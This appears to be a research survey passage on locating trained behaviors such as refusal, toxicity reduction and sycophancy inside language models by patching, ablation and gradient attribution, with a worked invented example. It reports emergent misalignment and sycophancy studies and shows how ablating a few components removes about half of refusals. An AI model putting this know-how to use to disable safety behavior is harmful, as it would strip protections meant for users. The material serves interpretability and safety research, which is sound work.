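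The small effects in late layers are also puzzling. If the patch covers the residual stream at every position, patching after the last layer gives the base model the tuned model's final state, so the two models' margins should then nearly match. A small effect there would mean that the margins barely differed before patching, and that patching at layer 8 moves the base model's margin far beyond the tuned model's.

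The comparison doesn't isolate preference training either. One figure labels the tuned model "DPO", while the methods section describes supervised fine-tuning. The two models are Meta's released base and Instruct versions, so the result reflects all the differences between them. The result may not extend to other models. *GRAFT*, which studies how activations change from layer to layer but doesn't use interventions, places alignment at layer 14, layer 20 or layers 29 to 30, depending on the architecture. Nguyen and colleagues found that the leading components for refusal also varied with the training method.

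### The site of a change or a point it passes through

A patch at layer 8 also transfers changes that training made in layers 0 to 7, so even a clear peak at layer 8 wouldn't show that training changed that layer.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) shows that where a preference appears to be located depends on which component is patched. The study patched between prompts in nine Qwen3 models to locate their preferences about time. Patching the whole residual stream restored half of the metric's difference at 65 to 70 percent of the network's depth, and all of it by 80 percent. Patching single MLP blocks never restored more than 40 percent and produced no sharp peak. The preference built up over many layers, although the residual-stream results alone could suggest that it was located in only a few.

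Patching tuned activations into a base model leaves the base model's later layers in place, and those layers may not respond to the new activations as the tuned ones would. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) measured this by pairing each model's earlier layers with each model's later layers, cutting at about 60 percent of the depth. The metric was the logit of the tuned model's predicted token minus the logit of the base model's predicted token, at the first position where the two predictions differed. Averaged over five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, swapping in the tuned later layers raised the metric by 0.76 when the earlier layers came from the base model and by 2.44 when they came from the tuned model. Most of the later layers' effect therefore depended on changes in the earlier layers.

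This dependence varies with the training. In OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics, the later layers raised the metric on math prompts by 3.43 when they followed the base model's earlier layers and by 3.28 when they followed OpenMath2's own. Zhou also trained models to give the same replies to either ordinary instructions or invented codes. Although the replies were the same, using the codes increased the dependence on earlier layers by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B.

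Copying weights instead of activations better identifies where training acted. A component's activation can change because its own weights changed or because its input did, and copying its weights transfers only the first kind of change. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two interventions in Llama-3.2-3B on instructions such as writing entirely in capital letters. The metric was how closely the activation at a chosen middle-to-late layer aligned with a direction for following the instruction.

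For the capital-letters task, activation patching mainly identified attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching mainly identified neurons in early layers. Ablating a few of the heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring them alone recovered little. Restoring the neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues infer that the early neurons create the signal and the heads gather it and pass it on. Activation patching effects can therefore peak in the middle layers even when important weight changes are in much earlier layers.

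A trained behavior can also be concentrated at certain positions in the text. A model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache, which its attention heads read as it writes a reply. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, fine-tuned three models on 12 tasks each and moved this cache between the base and fine-tuned versions. The base model answered in German or refused harmless requests when given the fine-tuned model's cache, and the fine-tuned model mostly stopped doing so when given the base model's. Sycophancy also transferred, more strongly when they moved the cache for the reply as well as the prompt. Skills such as extracting structured records generally did not transfer.

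After Qwen2.5-7B was trained on bad medical advice, 7.2 percent of its replies were misaligned. The base model gave no misaligned replies on its own, but 4.8 percent were misaligned when it used the fine-tuned model's cache throughout. For behaviors that transferred, much of the shift came from a few tokens in the system prompt and chat template, which were identical in every training example. A search over layers that patches all positions together would not show that the effect is concentrated in those tokens. Loos and Eberle used LoRA, and fine-tuned models relied less on their cache when the learning rate was higher or all weights were trained.

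### Testing the toxic-neuron explanation of DPO

The clearest case of a localization claim that later interventions narrowed comes from research on toxicity. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT-2 medium less toxic. They trained a probe to separate toxic from harmless comments, then selected the MLP neurons whose output weights align most closely with the probe's direction. Several of these neurons promote insults and swear words.

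DPO lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 but left these neurons' weights almost unchanged. The neurons became less active because small changes spread over earlier layers shifted the residual stream away from the states that activate them, which Lee and colleagues describe as a bypass. When they multiplied the input weights of seven such neurons by 10, toxicity returned to 0.458, so the neurons can still produce toxic text. But amplifying them might make any model more toxic, so this result doesn't show how much of DPO's effect came from their reduced activity.

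Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) measured that share by patching in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*. In the pre-DPO model, they set the toxic neurons' activations to their average post-DPO values and changed nothing else. The table gives the resulting fall in toxicity as a percentage of the fall DPO produced.

| Neurons patched | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
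| Neurons that promote toxic words | 19.7% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| 256 neurons closest to the probe | 23.9% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 16.5% |
| All active, toxic-aligned neurons that DPO made less toxic | 41% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| All neurons that DPO made less toxic | 121% | 85% | 94% | 117% |

The first row covers 59 neurons in GPT-2 medium and 3 to 14 in the other models. Reduced activity in the most toxic neurons therefore explains at most about a quarter of DPO's effect, and very little in Llama and Gemma. An earlier workshop paper, *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, estimated the share at 31.8 percent by projecting activations onto a toxicity probe. This method measures direct contributions rather than the effect of an intervention.

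These results are consistent with part of the original account. Lee and colleagues also found that DPO makes small changes across many neurons, and those changes could lower toxicity directly as well as by reducing the activation of the toxic neurons.

The last row is weaker evidence for the alternative from Yang and colleagues, in which four groups of neurons reproduce DPO's effect. Yang and colleagues group neurons by whether their output weights point toward or away from toxicity and whether their activation was positive or negative before DPO. The four groups together contain 52 to 58 percent of all MLP neurons. They exclude every neuron that DPO shifted toward toxicity, which probably explains why patching these groups can have a larger effect than DPO itself. This supports a distributed change but hardly narrows down where it is.

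The neurons' effects aren't additive, either. In Mistral, the group in the third row contains about 71,000 neurons, yet patching it had less effect than patching the 256 closest to the probe. Adding a second group raised the share from 2 to 63 percent. The effect attributed to each group therefore depends on the order in which researchers patch them.

Selecting neurons by how much their activations changed gives a smaller set. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B before and after DPO on harmlessness data. They ranked neurons by the size of the change in activation, then patched the activations of the top 20,000, or 3 to 6 percent of the total, from the DPO model into the earlier one at every step of generation. They report that this recovered over 90 percent of DPO's safety improvement, while patching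 the same number of random neurons in the same layers had no effect.

On the main test set, recovery calculated from the listed scores was 102 percent in Llama, 97 percent in Mistral and 81 percent in Gemma. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, it was between 71 and 82 percent. The training method could only rescale MLP activations, so it excluded changes to attention weights. A late neuron may also rank high because earlier neurons changed its input, so the change is visible and effective at the listed neurons, but training did not necessarily make it there.

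### Ranking features by their effect on misaligned replies

The features that change most between two models do not necessarily cause the behavior being studied. For example, a model trained on inaccurate health advice may activate medical features more strongly, but those features could contribute equally to accurate and inaccurate replies.

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI score sparse-autoencoder features using only the misaligned model. They sample an aligned and a misaligned reply to the same prompt. For each reply, they multiply the gradient of its log-probability with respect to a feature by the feature's distance from its average value on the prompt. This estimates how much the log-probability would fall if the feature were set to that average. A feature's score is its estimate for the misaligned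 reply minus its estimate for the aligned one, averaged over tokens and prompts.

| Feature | Activation above average | Gradient, misaligned reply | Gradient, aligned reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.6 |

In this invented example, feature A is much more active but supports both replies equally, so it scores zero.

They tested the score in two models. The first had been trained on inaccurate health information and had also become misaligned on unrelated topics, which is called emergent misalignment. The second sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't. They used 35 pairs of replies for the first model and 148 for the second. For each model, they took the 100 features with the highest scores and, for comparison, the 100 whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and a separate aligned one.

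They then checked both lists by steering with one feature at a time, suppressing it in the misaligned model and adding it to the aligned one. GPT-5 graded the replies. In both cases, more of the features chosen by the gradient score changed the behavior, and the average change was larger. The same feature ranked first each time. Adding it increased misalignment by 53 percent and inappropriate validation by 40 percent, more than any other feature on either list.

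This is good evidence that the score finds features useful for steering. It is weaker evidence about what caused the original replies, because the score estimates the effect of setting a feature to its average, while steering can push the feature well outside its usual range. Steering with the top feature also made the model write in a provocative and often violent style. The feature may work in both cases partly because the grader penalizes that style, even if the two models' original failures had different causes. Ablating each feature and measuring the change in the log-probabilities of the same replies would test the estimate directly.

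### Gradients and patching on preference metrics

Few studies compare gradients with patching on a preference or reward metric. Sun and colleagues ran the closest test between a base model and a tuned one, although their metric measures instruction following. They estimated each weight-patching effect by multiplying every weight's change during training by its gradient in the base model and adding up the products. The table shows what share of the top 20 heads and top 1,000 neurons by exact patching were also in the top 20 and top 1,000 by the estimate.

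| Model | Heads shared | Neurons shared | Exact patching of neurons | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66% | 80% | 25 hours | 6 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 53% | 5.6 days | 5 seconds |
| Llama-2-13B | 66% | 49% | 20 days | 28 seconds |

These overlaps are far above chance, and the estimate saves a great deal of time. But in the largest model it found only 49 percent of the most important neurons, which corresponds to a Jaccard overlap of 0.32. Agreement on neurons fell as the models grew, while agreement on heads stayed about the same.

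Any comparison of gradients with patching on a reward metric would have to avoid a problem that appears in the reward-model patching results in *reward-lens*. For one pair of replies that differed in helpfulness, the first layer's MLP block had the largest patching effect, 30.3 reward units, whereas the average difference between preferred and rejected replies was 6.4. That block's output depends heavily on which words are present, so replacing it with values from a different reply scrambles the information about the text that later layers receive. Its large effect may therefore be weak evidence of where the model computes its preference.

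## Testing a claim that a behavior has been located

A component can have a large measured effect because it carries the behavior, because it carries something every task needs, or because the intervention broke the model. Six tests can distinguish these cases. The list below starts with the test that needs the fewest runs.

1. Compute gradient estimates for all components on half of the contrast pairs, and check the ranking on the other half. A high, stable estimate makes a component a candidate for patching, nothing more.
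2. Patch the shortlist exactly, along with a random sample of the components left off it. The researcher can then state what each patched component does on its own, and roughly how much the screen missed.
3. Ablate the candidates together. If the behavior disappears, the set is necessary, even if no single member is.
4. Ablate random sets of the same size and type from similar layers. If these do little, the effect depends on which components are missing and not only on how many.
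5. Measure other abilities during the same ablation. If they hold up, the set is fairly specific to the behavior.
6. Generate full replies to new prompts and grade them. A claim about refusal itself, and not just the first word of a reply, needs this test.

If the shortlist is too long to patch in full, Zhang and Wang's reliability score can help decide which estimates to check.

Joint ablation is the hardest step to plan, because 1,056 heads and MLP blocks form 557,040 pairs. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) avoids testing every pair by removing one known component, then ranking the others by how much their own ablation effects have grown. This takes only one extra sweep. A larger effect doesn't prove that a component was a dormant backup, however. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reports that on the name-tracking task, seven heads that seemed to respond to damage were counterweights, which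 already oppose the other heads' output in the intact model.

### Matched controls, floors and ceilings

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) applies several of these tests to one claim about attention heads. Huang gave GPT-2 small prompts containing four random words followed by the first three again, so the correct next word was the fourth. Huang zeroed each of the model's 144 heads in turn and recorded how much the correct word's log-probability fell, in nats (natural-log units). Huang used half of the 200 examples to choose the five heads with the largest effects and the other half to test those heads.

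| Measurement | Five chosen heads | Random heads | Random heads, same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect per head on copying | 0.412 nats | 0.029 | 0.051 |
| Effect on copying minus effect on addition | 0.139 nats | 0.011 | not reported |

The ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same in both halves, with a Spearman correlation of 0.974. None of 1,000 random draws matched the chosen heads' effect on copying, whether or not the draws came from the same layers.

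The evidence that these heads are specific to copying is much weaker. Compared with random sets of heads, the difference of 0.139 had a p-value of 0.078. In Huang's repeat with 500 examples, the difference shrank to 0.056 and the p-value rose to 0.274. The first run implies that removing one of the chosen heads raised the loss on addition by 0.273 nats, about two-thirds of the increase on copying. Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, where damage can affect all later layers. A head needed for all text would rank high in any sample of examples, so the correlation of 0.974 rules out sampling noise but not general damage. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the chosen heads did pass the specificity test.

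Accuracy would have been a misleading measure. GPT-2 small solved none of the addition problems, so its accuracy on them could not fall (a floor effect), and any heads whose ablation hurt copying would have looked perfectly specific to it. The model copied correctly 99.5 percent of the time, which is so close to the ceiling that an ablation can lower its confidence considerably without changing any answers. Log-probability avoids both problems, although its meaning is unclear on a task the model can't do. An off-target task that the model solves perhaps 60 percent of the time would be a better test. Tests of refusal can have the same floor effect, because a model that almost never refuses harmless requests can't show a drop in refusals on them.

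Huang also found a fault in existing ablation code. An attention module multiplies the heads' combined outputs by a matrix before adding the result to the residual stream. The faulty code zeroed a head-sized slice after this multiplication, when every number already included contributions from all the heads. Its effects had a correlation of 0.057 with those of correct ablation, and the two top-five lists had no heads in common. To catch this fault, Huang checks that the ablation zeroes the intended slice of the matrix's input and leaves the rest unchanged. Patching a head with its own unchanged value wouldn't reveal the fault, because that has no effect either before or after the multiplication.

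Huang averaged the effects of single heads and never removed the five together, so the study doesn't test for redundancy. Huang also didn't repeat the test with mean or resample ablation.

### Damage to other abilities

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, studied why stronger reasoning can make models comply with harmful requests, and found a similar lack of specificity in neurons that matter for safety. They reworded harmful requests to make refusal certain, selected the MLP neurons whose activations rose most, and set those activations to zero.

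| Neurons set to zero | Change in misalignment rate | Change in mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-critical | +13.26% | −18.19% |
| Random | −2.19% | −7.32% |

The misalignment rate is the share of replies to harmful requests that a grader scored as harmful. General damage is an unlikely explanation for the increase, since a damaged model should be worse at giving harmful help. But the model also got worse at mathematics, so the neurons can't be purely a safety mechanism. Yan and colleagues conclude that safety and reasoning share neurons.

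Yan and colleagues' random control is fairly weak, because the search tends to select neurons with large activations, and zeroing a very active neuron probably does more damage than zeroing a typical one. Random neurons with similar average activation would be a better match, as layer-matched rows were for the weight edits. Yan and colleagues also recorded activations over both the request and the reply, so some of the neurons may respond to the wording of refusals.

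Side effects can also depend on how a model organizes its knowledge. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) held the data and removal methods fixed and varied the model. Models that kept different kinds of knowledge more separate lost less of what they were supposed to retain. A researcher could therefore find the right components and still be unable to remove them without damaging other knowledge.

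### Consistency and specificity of circuits

A set of components identified from many prompts may also fit few of them individually. Li and Subramani tested for this with 1,000 examples of each of their six tasks. They selected the top 10 percent of components for each example and defined the task's circuit as the components selected in at least half of the examples. Reuse is the share of an example's selected components that are in the circuit, averaged over the examples. If 17 of the 20 components selected for an example are in the circuit, that example's share is 85 percent.

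One study of six tasks measured specificity by zeroing a task's own circuit and then the circuits of the other five. The specificity gap is the accuracy lost when the task's own circuit is zeroed minus the average loss when the others are.

| Measure | Scoring method | Heads and MLP blocks | Single MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 4.5% |
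| Specificity gap | EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap | Relevance patching | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks recur across examples of a task, but removing another task's circuit hurts performance nearly as much as removing the task's own. Neuron circuits are much more specific to their task, but they include only a small part of what each example uses. Sparse-autoencoder features gave similar results to neurons in the one model where Li and Subramani tried them.

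A floor effect may explain part of the small gap for EAP-IG. In Gemma-2-2B, the circuit has 23 components (10 percent of 234), and more than 90 percent of them are MLP blocks. The model has only 26 MLP blocks, so removing the circuit removes most of them. That would ruin performance on almost any task, leaving no room for one circuit to do more harm than another. It would also leave too few MLP blocks outside the circuit for a random control with the same mix of components. This applies less to the other models, whose circuits contain more attention heads.

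Li and Subramani removed only the components that a task didn't share with another task. The effect was specific only for addition, which lost 95 percent of its accuracy while the other tasks lost 25 percent. For the remaining tasks, removing the unshared components harmed other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

Their comparison is a stricter control than a comparison with random components, most of which do very little. Removing a refusal circuit might harm refusal more than removing random components does, but no more than removing a circuit for arithmetic. None of their tasks involved refusal, so we don't know whether refusal circuits would pass.

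### Grading full replies

First-token metrics make it possible to compute gradients, but they measure refusal imperfectly. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* uses the log-probability of "I can't" as its metric in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. To check it, the researchers generated full replies to 11,000 prompts and had a language model and human reviewers label them. The metric accounted for about 88 percent of refusals. Its AUROC was 0.764, meaning it ranked a refused prompt below an answered one in nearly a quarter of comparisons.

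An intervention can also change how a reply starts without changing whether the model refuses. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) patched the last two prompt positions at each layer of a 64-layer model. From about layer 52 on, the patch had a consistently large effect on the logits of the reply's first token, but the paper distinguishes this effect from refusal in the full reply.

*Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) uses a judge model to read complete replies. It reports how often the tested model answers harmful prompts and how often it refuses harmless ones, with separate rates for plain and adversarial wording. Ablating a component that reacts to adversarial wording would change the two adversarial rates but not the two plain ones. A judge that only decides whether a reply is a refusal may count nonsense as an answer, so replies should also be graded on whether they give the requested help.

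### A refusal claim from screen to verdict

Suppose a researcher wants to locate refusal in an invented chat model with 32 layers, each with 32 heads and one MLP block. The researcher has 256 contrast pairs, each matching a harmful prompt with a harmless one, and uses 128 for the screen and the other 128 for patching. The refusal metric averages 6 on the harmful prompts and −4 on the harmless ones.

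For the screen, the researcher computes attribution-patching estimates in two directions: patching refusal out of the harmful run and patching it into the harmless one. The 20 highest-ranked components from each direction form a shortlist of 34 heads and 6 MLP blocks, and the ranking is similar on the other 128 pairs. The researcher then runs exact patching on all 40, plus 50 random heads. Because gradient estimates tend to be worst for MLP blocks, the researcher also patches the 26 blocks not on the shortlist. The total is 116 components, about a ninth of a full sweep.

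| Component | Estimate, patching out | Exact, patching out | Estimate, patching in | Exact, patching in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 7, layer 12 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| MLP 18 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Head 3, layer 15 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Head 21, layer 16 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.39 |

Head 7 has the highest estimate for patching out, but its slope levels off almost at once and the exact effect is close to zero, so the researcher drops it. MLP 18 has the largest single effect, even though its gradient estimate is small. A random sample of 50 components not on the shortlist would have had only a 5 percent chance of including MLP 18.

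Heads 3 and 21 can each produce refusal when patched in, but ablating either one alone has almost no effect, which suggests that they are redundant. Once head 3 is ablated, the effect of ablating head 21 rises from 0.02 to 0.43. Ablating both heads has an effect of 0.44, and ablating MLP 18 as well increases it to 0.72, moving the metric from 6 to −1.2.

As controls, the researcher draws 200 random sets, each with two heads from layers 15 and 16 and one MLP block. The MLP block comes from a nearby layer because layer 18 has only one. The average effect of these sets is 0.05, and the largest is 0.16. The researcher then generates replies to 400 new harmful requests, holding each ablated component at its average over harmless requests.

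| Result | Intact model | MLP 18 and heads 3 and 21 ablated | Random sets ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token favors compliance | 6% | 71% | 8% |
| Reply refuses | 92% | 48% | 90% |
| Reply evades the request | 4% | 17% | 5% |
| Reply gives the requested help | 4% | 35% | 5% |
| Mathematics accuracy | 62% | 58% | 60% (range 55–62%) |

The ablation seems to remove most refusals when replies are judged by their first token, but it removes about half when the full replies are judged, and only 35 percent of requests get real help. It lowers mathematics accuracy no more than ablating some of the random sets does. As a stricter control, the researcher ablates the three components that matter most for arithmetic, and the model still refuses 86 percent of the harmful requests.

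The researcher can conclude that MLP 18 and the two heads are jointly necessary for about half of the model's refusals of requests like these, and that each head can compensate for the loss of the other. The researcher can't claim that the set produces refusal on its own, because the patches into harmless runs were scored only on the first token. The set also isn't the only location, since 48 percent of replies are still refusals. The 50 random heads all had effects below 0.05, but with a sample of that size, up to about 55 of the 990 heads that missed the shortlist could have larger effects.

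### Whether the located part is the best place to edit

Many researchers locate a behavior in order to change it. Zhang and colleagues organize their survey around this sequence, with localization as the diagnosis and steering as the treatment. But a component that carries a behavior may not be the best place to change it. Nguyen and colleagues' steering results suggested this for layers.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the assumption on facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They used causal tracing, which corrupts the subject of the prompt with noise and then patches in clean activations. They then overwrote each fact by editing the weights of one MLP layer. Across 652 facts, the tracing effect at layer 6 had a correlation of −0.13 with the success of an edit there, and at most other layers the correlation was near zero. The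 choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

This contrast looks sharper than it is because edits scored above 96 percent on average at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals. When they designed the edit to closely resemble causal tracing, tracing predicted success to some extent, but the choice of layer was still a much better predictor.

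Later replies show that the answer depends on what researchers locate and what the edit has to achieve. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the MLP layers that look up a fact from the later components that turn it into an answer. Editing the components picked by causal tracing or attribution patching often worked no better than fine-tuning the whole model. Edits to the lookup layers carried over better to multiple-choice questions, and the old facts were harder to bring back by retraining the model on half of them.

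*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compares gradients with interventions directly. Its two main models, LLaDA and Dream, fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right.

| Spearman correlation with causal tracing, across layers | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Zeroing MLP outputs | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Success of edits | 0.98 | 0.33 |

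Gradients and interventions agreed closely on where the models recall facts, but in Dream this agreement was a poor guide to where to edit, because edits worked across a much wider range of layers. The correlations compare averages over many facts and overlapping windows of layers, which smooths the curves, so they can be high even if tracing can't predict the best layer to edit for a particular fact. Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing can make that prediction. Park and Jo chose their edit layers by trying them all.

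Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, compared truthfulness edits at selected heads with edits at random heads, a control that the original work on inference-time intervention lacked. In Alpaca-7B, simple shifts along the difference of means worked much better at 16 heads chosen by probe accuracy than at random ones. But when they trained the edits to favor true answers, 16 random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and both sets did nearly as well as training edits at all the heads. They also trained edits at 24 random heads, one head at a time. Five of these edits worked just as well, though none of the five heads had high probe accuracy. Training can apparently produce a new behavior using many different heads, so a successful trained edit is very weak evidence that the model normally uses the edited head for that behavior.

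Research on unlearning, the removal of specific knowledge from a trained model, supports the same conclusion. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) found that successful unlearning does not require changing any particular set of weights. Which weights change may still affect whether the removal lasts. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) trained models so that personal details of invented people could change only preset weights, so the correct location was known. It then scored how well each unlearning method's weight changes singled out those weights, with 0.5 as chance and 1 as perfect.

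For email addresses in the smaller model, the strongest existing method scored 0.515, yet it suppressed the addresses almost as well as a method given the correct weights, which scored 0.915. When Boglioni and colleagues trained the models further on other people's details, the model edited at the correct weights leaked the fewest of the removed addresses. For phone and driver's license numbers, the two methods held up equally well. The details in these models were confined to preset weights scattered at random. Ordinary training doesn't confine knowledge or refusal this way, so a correct location may be much harder to define in a normal model.

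### Minimum tests for common claims

| Claim | Minimum test | Common false positive |
|---|---|---|
| This component is worth patching | Gradient estimates in both directions, checked on held-out pairs | A steep slope that soon levels off |
| This component is necessary | Exact patching out on new pairs | An early component that carries the words of the prompt |
| This set is necessary, though no member is | Single and joint ablation, with matched random sets | General damage from removing several components |
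| This component is sufficient | Exact patching in, with full replies | A refusal opening followed by compliance |
| This set is specific to refusal | Tests of other abilities away from floor and ceiling, and ablation of other tasks' circuits | No measured harm on a task the model already fails |
| This set controls refusal and not just its wording | Full replies graded for the help they give | Evasions without a stock refusal phrase |
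| This is the only location | Repeated searches after removing each set found | A search that can't detect backups |
| This is the best place to edit | The same edit at many sites, including random ones | A trained edit that would work almost anywhere |
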